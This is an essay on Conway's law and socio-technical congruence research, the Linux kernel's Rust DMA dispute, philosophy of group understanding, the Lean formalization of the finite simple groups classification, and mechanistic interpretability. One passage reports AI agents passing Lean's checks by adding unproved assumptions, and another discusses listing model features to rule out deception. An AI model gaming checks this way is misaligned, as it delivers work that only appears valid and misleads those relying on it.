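Melvin Conway argued in "How Do Committees Invent?" that the structure of a system copies the pattern of communication among the people who designed it. He submitted the article in 1967 to the *Harvard Business Review*, which rejected it because he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* published it in April 1968, and Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*. Bacchelli illustrates it with two compilers. A team of five wrote one that worked in five steps, and a team of three wrote one that worked in three.

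Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, set out Conway's reasoning. Before the design work starts, managers provisionally divide the system and give each part to a group. People then talk mostly within their own group. Two components rarely fit together by chance, so if they work together, their designers must have agreed on an interface. If the designers never talked, the components will have no working connection, though a hidden one may make the system fail.

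The mirroring hypothesis predicts more generally that ties between people will match the dependencies in their work. The ties can be conversations, a shared office or a shared employer. In 1967 James Thompson, who studied organisations, argued that people whose tasks depend on each other should work in the same place and talk more, so in his account the work shapes the organisation rather than the reverse.

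Conway's law predicts that the structure of code will match how its developers communicate, but not that software gets worse when the two don't match. The law could therefore hold everywhere and still be of little use to a manager. To test whether mismatches make software worse, researchers need to measure them.

### Calculating who needs to talk to whom

Marcelo Cataldo, James Herbsleb and their colleagues call their measure socio-technical congruence. It is the share of the coordination that dependencies in the code call for that actually takes place between developers. Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (2013), first work out who needs to coordinate:

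CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

TA is a table of who works on what, with a row for each developer and a column for each file. TD shows which files depend on each other. Multiplying TA by TD links each developer to the files connected with their own. Multiplying that result by TAᵀ, which is TA with its rows and columns swapped, links them to the people who work on those files. In the final table, CR, any number above zero means that two people need to coordinate.

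congruence = pairs who need to coordinate and do / pairs who need to coordinate

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each work on one file. Ana's file depends on Ben's, and Ben's depends on Cy's. Because each person has only one file, CR looks the same as the table of dependencies:

| | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cy | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal only links people to themselves, so two pairs need to coordinate, Ana with Ben and Ben with Cy. If only Ana and Ben talk, congruence is 1/2. If Ana starts changing Cy's file, she needs to coordinate with him too, and congruence falls to 1/3 unless they talk.

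In the original example, the formula does not require Ana and Cy to talk, although a change in Cy's file could affect Ana's through Ben's. The project relies on Ben to notice any such effect, so a congruence of 1 would not guarantee that anyone understood how all three files work together.

The result also depends on how researchers identify dependencies. They can look for functions in one file that call functions in another, or for files that developers have often changed together. Cataldo and Herbsleb use the second method because it had been significantly better at predicting the need to coordinate in their earlier work. Two files can depend on each other without either calling the other, for instance if one writes data in a format that the other reads.

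### Tests in companies

*Identification of Coordination Requirements* (Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues, 2006) reports the first test, which used data from one large software project. The people a developer needed to coordinate with changed often and were frequently in other teams. Work took less time when developers coordinated with the people the formula identified. The most productive developers changed how they used electronic communication over time and reached higher congruence. Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley (2008) likewise found that congruence significantly reduced the time developers took to resolve modification requests, such as bug fixes or new features.

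Cataldo and Herbsleb then tested whether congruence was also related to failures. They studied one company that made a data-storage system and another that made software for cars. For each file, they calculated what share of the pairs of developers who needed to coordinate were on the same team. They then estimated how likely the file was to need a defect fix, allowing for its length, its dependencies and how much developers had changed it.

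| | Data storage | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 114 | 380 |
| Teams | 8 | 37 |
| Sites | 3 | 8 |
| Months of data | 39 | 65 |
| Lowest and highest congruence of any file | 0.16 and 0.42 | 0.01 and 0.89 |
| Fall in the estimated chance of failure from lowest to highest | 18.6% | 7.6% |

The effect was larger at the storage company, which had a newer product and less established procedures, even though congruence varied much less there. The pattern of dependencies mattered more than the teams. When the files connected to a given file were also closely connected to each other, the estimated chance of failure was up to 72% lower at the storage company and 90% lower at the car company.

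Being on the same team also shows only that people had an opportunity to talk. The storage company kept its chat logs and developers' comments on each request, so Cataldo and Herbsleb could check for real exchanges. Congruence based on chats and on comments was also associated with fewer failures.

Nagappan, Murphy and Basili, in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality* (2008), studied a company's hierarchy rather than its communication. They used eight measures to predict which of 3,404 compiled files from Windows Vista, containing more than 50 million lines of code, would fail in the six months after release. One measure was based on the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made at least 75% of the changes to a file. Another counted the departments that had each made more than 10% of the changes. A third counted the engineers who had worked on the file and then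 left Microsoft.

They compared the result with five models based on more familiar measures. In the table, precision is the share of flagged files that were prone to failure, and recall is the share of failure-prone files that the model flagged.

| Model based on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount and frequency of changes | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity | 79.3% | 66.0% |
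| Dependencies | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests ran | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational model did best on both, but this is weak evidence for Conway's law. Two of its eight measures were the number of engineers who had worked on a file and the number of times they had changed it. Both predict defects in many projects, however the organisation is structured, and later work on minor contributors had the same problem. Nagappan and colleagues did not publish a model without these two measures, so it is unclear how much the hierarchy itself contributed. They also did not measure who talked to whom.

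A study at IBM found less evidence that congruence helps. Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011), in *Does Socio-Technical Congruence Have an Effect on Software Build Success?*, followed 151 developers at seven sites who were working on a tool for software teams. They counted a build as successful if the latest code could be combined into a running program. Congruence was related to success only for certain types of build, and in some situations higher congruence was associated with more failed builds. Many builds succeeded even though none of the pairs who needed to coordinate had done so. The gaps in coordination were larger in successful builds than in failed ones.

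### Open-source projects as an exception

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of the mirroring hypothesis, from software and semiconductors to cars and construction. In 68 of them, researchers had checked whether ties between people matched technical dependencies:

| Result | Companies and industries (50 studies) | Open collaborative projects (18 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 70% | 28% |
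| Partial match | 22% | 17% |
| No match | 8% | 56% |

Most of the open projects produced software. The contrast with companies is striking, but the 56% represents only ten studies, and Colfer and Baldwin consider one of those flawed. In another five, people worked closely together in temporary groups. Colfer and Baldwin point out that these people communicated while they worked, so such groups hardly contradict the hypothesis. The remaining four studies found that a project's core developers worked on many different modules.

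Open-source developers can also coordinate without talking. They inspect the current code, submit a change and see what happens, and they can undo the change if it causes damage. Researchers call this stigmergy, a term also used for the way ants respond to changes other ants have made to their surroundings. Kernel developers can coordinate in a similar way through linux-next. If two changes conflict, the developers who wrote them may find out from a failed build without having discussed their plans. This works for conflicts that stop the build or fail a test, but a rare problem like the one between the file system and the memory-management code could easily get through.

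In the other 74 studies, researchers asked whether organisations did better when their structure matched the technology. In 20 of the 64 company studies, firms that understood technology beyond their own tasks did well, and no study found such firms doing badly. This gives some reason to want people who know more than their own part, although researchers often choose successful firms to study and so may have missed failures.

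When Chrysler outsourced the windscreen wipers for the Jeep Cherokee, it gave the supplier a written specification of the interface, but the supplier misunderstood parts of it and the design failed. The companies started again with daily phone calls and frequent meetings, and succeeded. The written specification had not been enough, because the supplier also needed to know what Chrysler meant by it. Supporters of modular design assume that a good interface makes this extra knowledge unnecessary. That assumption is more realistic once people have used the interface for years.

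The largest test in open source found almost no benefit from congruence. Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence*, studied 25 projects, including Hadoop, Lucene and Subversion but not Linux. They divided each project's history into three-month periods and looked for pairs of developers who had changed the same file or two files that depended on each other. Then they checked whether the pair had exchanged emails or comments on the project's issue tracker. One of their measures compares the number of cases in which the pair communicated (Y) with the number in which they did not (N):

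r = 2 × (N − Y) / (N + Y)

The score is −2 if every pair communicated, 2 if none did, and 0 if half did, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Cy.

Mauerer and colleagues tested whether these scores predicted how many bugs a file had for its length, or how much of its code developers changed, while allowing for other influences such as the number of developers. The communication measure rarely made up more than 10% of the model's total weight, and often less than 5%. More communication went with better results in some periods and worse in others. The findings were much the same whether they compared communication with bugs in the same period, the one before or the one after.

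Mauerer and colleagues' figures for the database HBase also show that the expected conversations seldom took place. The median file scored 2, which means that none of the pairs of developers who supposedly needed to talk about it had done so through the project's mailing list or issue tracker. The average of 1.6 corresponds to a congruence of about 10%. Either developers rarely needed these conversations or they had them elsewhere, though Mauerer and colleagues think it implausible that developers used other channels much.

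### Why the results conflict

Mauerer and colleagues argue that their findings differ from Cataldo's mainly in interpretation. In one of Cataldo's studies of resolution time, the coefficient for congruence was −0.05, compared with −0.4 for a request's priority. A manager can raise a request's priority with one click, but improving congruence may require reorganising the company, and an effect can be statistically significant yet too small to justify that.

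This comparison somewhat understates the importance of congruence. Each coefficient gives the effect of a one-unit change, and a step up in priority is not comparable with a change in the share of pairs who talk. Raising one request's priority also tends to delay others, so a manager cannot speed up all the work that way. But the broader point holds, since even in Cataldo and Herbsleb's own figures, team structure had a modest effect compared with the pattern of dependencies.

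The studies also measured communication differently: as sharing a team, commenting on the same request or replying to an email. *Improving Software Engineering Team Communication Through Stronger Social Networks* (2025), which applies Cataldo's method to student teams, counts only messages that one student posts in a thread another started. It would not count a student who reads the thread and changes their code accordingly without posting.

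A further difficulty is that developers talk more when a change looks risky or a build has already failed. Communication could then prevent many bugs and still appear to have no effect, because it is most common where bugs are most likely. This might explain why Kwan and colleagues found larger gaps in coordination in successful builds. Mauerer and colleagues' comparison of different periods cannot rule out that problems prompted the communication, because a bug and the discussion of it often fall within the same three months.

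Most importantly, congruence counts every pair of developers whose files are connected, but many of their changes need no discussion. If Ben makes a function faster without changing what it returns, Ana can carry on as before. Information hiding is meant to keep most changes of this kind. Suppose one connected change in twenty alters something the other developer relies on. Failing to discuss that change could be serious, but it would barely affect an average over all twenty. The open-source results are therefore good evidence that projects need not raise their overall congruence, but much weaker evidence that developers can safely change a shared interface without telling anyone.

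Researchers could test this in the kernel with patches that change how a shared function behaves. The script that tells developers where to send a patch looks mainly at the files the patch changes, so it can miss people whose code merely calls the function. A program could send a random half of these patches to the maintainers of the calling code as well. Researchers would then count the regressions that later appeared in that code and record whether the extra recipients had replied. Fewer regressions among the patches with extra recipients would show that communication prevents bugs, and the random selection would rule out the possibility that riskier patches had attracted more discussion. If there was no difference even when people replied, existing reviews and tests were probably catching most of the problems.

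Such a study should treat busy periods, such as the kernel's merge window, separately. *Development Bursts, Socio Technical Congruence, and Delivery* (2026) argues that researchers who expect congruence to change only gradually can miss short periods of intense work, when teams find it hardest to coordinate.

### The dispute over Rust and DMA

Developers can also talk at length and still disagree about who has to understand how their code connects. Most of the kernel is written in C, but since 2022 it has also accepted some code in Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. Rust drivers use the kernel's C functions through bindings, Rust code that wraps those functions and enforces rules for using them safely.

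Abdiel Janulgue wrote Rust bindings for the kernel's code for direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read and write memory without the processor copying the data. In January 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who helped maintain the C code, rejected the bindings. They were in a separate directory, and the Rust developers offered to maintain them, but Hellwig objected to a kernel written in more than one language, which he thought would be much harder to maintain.

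Kernel developers usually fix any code that their interface changes break, so a C programmer who changed a DMA function might have to fix Rust code they could not read. The Rust developers' offer would spare C programmers from learning Rust but make them depend on someone else to finish the job. If nobody finished it in time, the Rust drivers would stop working.

Torvalds sided with the Rust developers in February, pointing out that the patches did not touch the DMA code. He told Hellwig that maintainers who wanted nothing to do with Rust could ignore it, but that they would then have no say over how Rust developers used their interfaces. Hellwig soon stepped down as a maintainer of the DMA code, and the bindings went into Linux 6.15.

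A congruence score would not have captured what this argument was about, because it would count Hellwig and the Rust developers as having coordinated successfully once they exchanged emails about connected code. The formula also treats a dependency as the same in both directions, whereas the bindings depend on the C code but not the reverse. The people writing the bindings had to understand the rules for DMA, such as when a driver can safely free memory that a device has been using. Hellwig did not have to understand Rust, as long as someone who did was available whenever the C interface changed.

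Torvalds's decision therefore leaves most of the learning to the people who chose to build on someone else's code. That division is reasonable, and researchers could use the commit history to test how well it works. They could count how often changes to the C code broke the bindings, and check who repaired them and whether the repair arrived before the next release. They would find it harder to count the improvements that C programmers never attempted because they did not want to wait for a Rust developer.

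## Whether a team can understand what none of its members understands

After Torvalds's decision on Rust, perhaps nobody will know both the DMA code and its bindings well, yet drivers that use them have to work. People naturally say that the kernel's developers understand it collectively. This could mean only that each part has someone who understands it, in which case a deadlock between a file system and the memory-management code can still surprise everyone. Any further collective understanding has to come from how the developers work together. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1980s, mostly using examples from science.

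### Hardwig's dilemma

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts with a layman who believes a claim on the word of an expert who has evidence for it. The layman has only good reasons to think that the expert has looked into the matter properly. Hardwig considers the layman's belief rational, but points out that these reasons add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of people who rely on each other must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

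Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 99-author physics paper about short-lived "charmed" particles. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The team then split into five regional groups to examine more than two million pictures, in which they found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Hardwig says that many people who co-author such a paper do not know where a given number in it came from.

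He reduces the problem to five people:

- A knows m, and B knows n.
- C relies on A for m, and knows that if m is true, so is o.
- D relies on B for n and on C for o, and knows that if both are true, so is p.
- E relies on D for p.

None of the five has all the evidence for p. Hardwig rejects the conclusion that nobody knows p, because it would mean that most modern research could never produce knowledge. He suggests that either D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the five know it only as a community. He leaves the choice to the reader, but thinks the second answer may be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand what it knows.

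When Torvalds merges a driver patch he has not read, he is roughly in E's position. He may know that the patch is right because he trusts the maintainer who sent it, but understanding is harder to get this way. If the maintainer tells him that a device needs a delay at start-up, he knows about the delay but not whether next year's version of the device will need it too. Secondhand knowledge may be enough for merging patches, but somebody has to understand the delay before anyone can safely change it.

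### A ship's crew and two repair shops

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described his study of navigation on a US Navy ship that he called the USS Palau. Near land, sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their directions by telephone. A colleague wrote the directions down, and another drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. Neither the sailors on deck nor the person drawing the lines needed to see both the landmarks and the chart.

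On one approach to harbour, the ship lost power and its main compass failed, so the team had to do extra arithmetic for every direction. They gradually came to divide the arithmetic in a way nobody had planned. *Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2019) quotes Hutchins's conclusion that nobody on the bridge, not even the captain or the navigator, could have brought the ship safely to anchor alone.

Kenneth Boyd takes such cases as a reason to think that groups can understand things. On his account, understanding something means having a correct picture of it and of the reasons for it, and grasping how the two are connected. People who grasp something can usually explain it in their own words and work out what would happen in a similar case.

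The simplest theory is that a group understands something if most of its members do. Boyd objects with the example of two historians who disagree about why Rome fell. One blames invasions and the other corruption, and in the example either cause alone would have been enough. Both historians understand part of why Rome fell, but they cannot agree on a joint explanation.

Adding up what members believe also gives contradictory results. Suppose a server failed because its disk was full and its backup had stopped, and three engineers look into it:

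| Engineer | The full disk contributed | The stopped backup contributed | Both together caused the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A vote on each cause produces the right explanation, while a vote on the whole explanation rejects it.

Boyd therefore prefers a theory in which a group's understanding does not depend solely on whether its members understand. He compares grasping an idea to grasping a rope. Four friends can pull a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. Similarly, a group grasps an explanation if the explanation and its reasons are represented somewhere in the group, and the members knowingly rely on each other to reach it. In a large laboratory, people may rely directly on only their own team, as long as the teams rely on each other.

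Boyd illustrates this with two garages that employ equally good specialists. In the first, each mechanic trusts the others to have done their part. In the second, they distrust each other, barely talk and keep rechecking each other's work. Both can fix a car that makes a strange noise. But if the noise comes from the brakes and the wheel alignment together, he thinks only the first could explain it.

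The example does not separate trust from communication. The mechanics in the second garage fail to explain the noise because they do not share what they find, and they could do that without trusting each other. Kernel developers also recheck each other's work when they review patches. XZ Utils had plenty of trust but too little checking, so members' reliance on one another is poor evidence that a team understands something unless they can find out when that reliance is misplaced.

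### The view that only individuals understand

Critics deny that there is anything in such cases besides the people. Ludwig argues in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* that a group can solve a problem without there being a further agent above its members, even if no member could have solved it alone. It is enough that several agents brought about the result. When four friends pull a man out with a rope, for example, they are the only agents pulling.

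If Ludwig is right, the Palau's safe arrival does not show that the crew as a group knew or understood anything. Boyd anticipates a similar objection, that groups produce understanding but only individuals possess it. He replies that nobody in the good garage understands how to fix a whole car, so if anything has that understanding, it must be the garage. He adds that customers treat the garage, rather than any one mechanic, as the expert.

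A critic can answer that neither the garage nor any one mechanic needs to have this understanding. Each mechanic understands some repairs, and the garage is organised so that every fault reaches someone who can deal with it. When the brake and alignment specialists work out the cause of the noise together, at least one of them probably ends up understanding it. Boyd's case would be stronger with an example of an explanation that the group could give but none of its members could follow. The 99-author paper is closer to such an example than the garage is.

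People running a software project don't need to settle this dispute. Both sides accept that some groups can explain and repair things that no member fully understands, while other groups with equally able members cannot. They disagree about what to call this difference, but it is more useful to a project to know what the successful groups have that the others lack.

### Three conditions for divided understanding

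A team's understanding depends partly on its members knowing whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner used the term transactive memory for a system in which people remember different things and remember who knows what. In 1991 Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested it on 118 people who had been dating their partners for at least three months. They paired some people with their own partner and others with someone else's, and gave each pair material to memorise without talking. Real couples remembered more than new pairs when they could divide the work as they liked. When the experimenters told each person which subjects to remember, such as food for one and history for the other, the new pairs remembered more.

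The couples apparently already had a division of labour, and the imposed one interfered with it. A list of who is responsible for what can therefore help strangers but be less useful to long-standing colleagues than what they know about each other.

The Palau's crew also had a way of noticing mistakes. Three lines on a chart rarely cross at exactly one point, so they usually form a small triangle. If the triangle is large, the person drawing it knows that something is wrong, even without knowing who made the error. Taken together with Hardwig's point that every chain must end in evidence, these cases suggest that divided understanding has three conditions:

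- **Someone understands every part.** In a large software project, this means that for each file somebody could explain why the code works as it does, whoever wrote it.
- **Members can find that person.** The kernel's MAINTAINERS file serves as a record of who knows what, although strictly it lists who answers for the code.
- **Someone or something checks how the parts combine.** Kernel developers do this through review, tests and linux-next, and congruence measures only whether the people concerned talk to each other.

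A project can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. The check on how parts combine differs from the other two because it doesn't always require understanding. A team can see that a build has failed, or that a triangle is too large, without yet knowing why.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematicians faced all three problems with the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest in mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before. Finite groups break down into simple groups, somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which fall into several infinite families, apart from 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

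According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In 2015 Scientific American noted that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* examines the role of trust and consensus in this work, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell's *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (2023) uses it to study how a group can know a theorem.

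Daniel Gorenstein drew up a 16-step plan for the proof in 1972 and announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. It still had a gap concerning quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with another 1,221 pages. The proof had remained incomplete for two decades even though the community had specialists in its various parts.

Mathematicians also feared that the few people who knew how the articles fitted together would die before anyone had consolidated them. Gorenstein had begun to rewrite the proof with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon so that later generations could check it, but he died in 1992. *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that the work was still only partly done in July 2015. By then Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon had published a 350-page overview. The fear resembles the worry behind truck factors, since without these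 people, readers of the articles might no longer be able to find out which results a given step relied on.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released the first complete computer-checked version. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. That is slightly more lines than the Linux kernel's source code has.

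The agents also had trouble combining the parts. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞*, reports that they often proved a claim by adding an assumption nobody had proved. It compares this to showing that a bridge can carry a heavy lorry by assuming its piers are strong enough. Lean accepted each argument because the conclusion followed from the assumption, but the results did not fit together. Axiom deleted tens of thousands of lines. Later, when progress stalled, it split the work into smaller tasks and had the agents explain how the small proofs would combine.

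Most of the errors the project found in the published articles were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions. Thirty-four departures from the published record were more noteworthy. For example, Aschbacher and Smith stated in a lemma that two quantities were equal, but in one case they were not. Replacing the equation with an inequality corrected the lemma, but later steps had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier argument to cover them.

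The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, which mathematicians use to show that nothing is missing from the list. Walter had assumed that a certain operation on groups in one family always led to groups in the same family, and the agents found exceptions. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that the theorem is true but Walter's proof was flawed. Axiom consulted Lyons and Solomon, and the main idea for a new route to the theorem came from a theory Solomon had put forward in 1976.

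For forty years, anyone who relied on Walter's proof depended on one of Hardwig's chains with a faulty link. Their belief was true, but the person they relied on lacked sound evidence for it. Specialists had vouched for every part of the work, but it is harder to establish that they understood every part. Even so, about a hundred people working mostly by hand had reached the right list and a largely correct proof, a considerable success for divided work.

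### What the computer check secures

Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and axioms, so nobody has to trust a hundred authors, or the agents, to have reasoned properly. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a version of the statement that doesn't exclude 0 is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

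For the classification, a person now needs to read only the definitions that matter, which take up about 5,600 lines, instead of 15,000 pages. Xena considers Axiom's success in proving the statement by far the best evidence that these definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

But running the check does not help anyone understand why the theorem is true. A mathematician who runs it learns that there are exactly 26 sporadic groups, but may be no better able to explain why there is no 27th. By Boyd's test, that mathematician does not understand the result and is in E's position, except that they rely on a program instead of D. Reading all 43.1 million lines at a thousand an hour would take about 21 years of full-time work, and many of the lines record steps too small to reveal the strategy.

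The formal version could still help people learn the proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, includes a map of the argument, so a newcomer can trace what a result depends on without first finding an elderly expert. Confidence that the theorem is correct no longer depends on those experts, but their knowledge of which approaches might work was still useful in October, when Walter's argument failed and someone had to suggest another.

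Kernel developers have no equivalent of those 5,600 lines. Nobody has written a complete and exact statement of what Linux should do, so builds and tests can check how its parts combine only in the cases someone thought to include. For other cases, the project needs people who understand enough of two neighbouring parts to notice when they conflict.

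## What divided understanding of software implies for interpreting frontier models

Frontier AI models also lack a complete and exact statement of what they should do, and their parts are harder to identify. Each model is a neural network with billions of weights, which are numbers set by training, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), the aim is to specify those computations completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, an informal outline of a program.

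Researchers often compare interpreting neural networks with reading software. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early Anthropic paper that likens it to turning a compiled program back into source code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says his colleague Chris Olah was one of the first to attempt it systematically. Olah notes in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) that people can reduce any program to machine instructions, but programmers rarely work at that level. He hopes researchers will find larger structures in networks too.

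These comparisons concern how to read a model. The kernel's experience bears on whether many people could divide the reading among themselves.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers usually treat features, patterns of activity that stand for something recognisable, as a network's parts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron, one of the network's basic units, responds to a single feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Some real neurons do this, but others respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap.

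The smallest example has two features and one internal number, h. Let x₁ be 1 if a picture contains a car and 0 if not, and let x₂ do the same for a cat. The network stores only the difference, and later recovers each feature by ignoring negative values:

h = x₁ − x₂

recovered x₁ = max(0, h)

recovered x₂ = max(0, −h)

| In the picture | h | Recovered x₁ (car) | Recovered x₂ (cat) |
|---|---|---|---|
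| Car only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat only | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network makes a mistake only when a picture contains both a car and a cat, because the two features then cancel out, which researchers call interference. If cars and cats each appear independently in one picture in a hundred, both appear in one in ten thousand. The network can therefore store the second feature with very few extra mistakes.

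Elhage and colleagues found pairs like this when they trained small networks to store 20 features in five internal numbers. When the features were common, a network stored only the five most important. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them by overlapping them. Much of what a language model learns is rare. Elhage and colleagues give the example of some members of their own team, whose names presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words).

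Circuits are groups of features and the weights that connect them. In an image model, features for a dog's snout, fur and eyes can together activate a feature for a dog's head.

Enumerative safety is the proposal to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous. Elhage and colleagues want to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they hope a complete list would also expose problems nobody had thought of. They acknowledge that looking for a "deception" feature would not be enough, because a model has to represent deception to understand a crime novel. A more useful claim would be that no such feature takes part in the circuits that choose the model's actions. Analysts would therefore need to know how features connect as well as what each one represents. Olah calls the idea highly speculative and thinks there is a significant chance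 it won't work.

### The argument from Linux to models

The case for dividing this work among many people has four steps:

1. Nobody understands the whole of Linux.
2. People still repair it and rely on it, because different people understand different parts.
3. A model also has parts that people can study separately.
4. Many analysts could therefore understand a model between them well enough to rely on it, even if none of them understood the whole.

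The kernel's history supports the claims about Linux. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that models have separable parts, which they value because separability would let people "reason about the model without fitting the whole thing in our heads". The conclusion about teams of analysts is an inference from software, and neither they nor Olah uses maintainers as an example.

A complete list would certainly need a team. Olah notes that large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features. Suppose a model has ten million features, and an analyst needs ten minutes to study each one and write a label:

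10,000,000 × 10 minutes ≈ 1.67 million hours ≈ 830 person-years

This assumes a working year of 2,000 hours. A thousand analysts would need about ten months. That is a large project but not an absurd one, since about three times as many developers contributed to Linux 7.3 alone. Like a software team, the analysts would also need to know who had studied which parts and have a way to check how the parts combine.

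Olah himself raises several of the difficulties, including the need for worst-case guarantees, changes between models and doubts about AI analysts. Comparing a model with the kernel, whose parts have designers and authors, reveals other weaknesses.

### Parts that nobody designed

Parnas divided programs into modules so that a programmer could use one without knowing how it worked. Language models aren't trained to have this separation. In most of them, each layer adds its results to a running total that all later layers can read, so any feature may affect almost any later computation. The kernel's code also shares memory, but its programmers agree to go through interfaces.

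Superposition makes the work of interpreting a model harder to divide among analysts. Olah explains that features interfere least if they seldom occur together, so a network works best when unrelated features share neurons. If one analyst studied the neurons most active on medical text, those neurons might also respond to football results, which would be assigned to another analyst.

The overlap also creates misleading connections, in which two features appear to influence each other only because they share neurons. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these "interference weights" as a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs mainly to avoid them. An attribution graph traces which features led to one output, so it can describe that case without sorting out every connection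 in the model.

Olah replies that features may have their own organisation. They often form families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language. An analyst who knows the pattern can look up the right neuron by word and language. In some image models with separate branches, similar neurons were grouped in the same branch, and a small experiment suggested that networks without branches are organised similarly. If so, analysts might recover something like subsystems, as Eichinger did from overlapping entries in the kernel's MAINTAINERS file. But the grouping did not hold in the later layers of the branched networks, probably because of superposition.

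Nick Cammarata, who helped develop the idea of superposition and now works at the AI company Goodfire, thinks researchers have exaggerated the problem. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and others had misread the early evidence. A famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes it was responding to a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

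Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise as neurons extend their range during training. One neuron that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also improved InceptionV1's design without changing its size or training data. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he could easily interpret at least 99% of those in the new one.

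His evidence for language models is more preliminary. In an audit of Qwen3-32B, he separately counted the two directions in which a neuron can be active. About 90% of these directions had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The shares depend on what counts as one job and on how much weak activity the audit includes.

Other researchers were less optimistic. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata and Hilton may be measuring different things. A person could know what every file in the kernel is for and still be unable to explain how the kernel shares a processor between programs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't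 think it changed the overall picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

If Cammarata is right, analysts can divide up individual neurons among themselves and will have much less overlap to untangle. They would still lack interfaces that define which effects of a neuron they could safely ignore. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

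### Knowledge that no author had

A new maintainer can usually learn about a driver from its author, or at least from old emails and commit messages. Without that help, the developers Robillard interviewed often could not tell what the code was meant to do. Every analyst of a model also starts without that help, because nobody ever knew what the model's internal parts were for.

Analysts can make up for some of this by experiment. They can switch off any neuron, watch what changes and repeat the test on millions of texts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gave this work to AI agents, which wrote short descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways:

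| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Use the description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Switch the neuron off and replace its strong activity with a simulation based on the description | Recovered 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired |
| Use the description to write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activity than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens |

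These results are a great advance on 2023. According to Cammarata, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons that year, even by its most generous measure.

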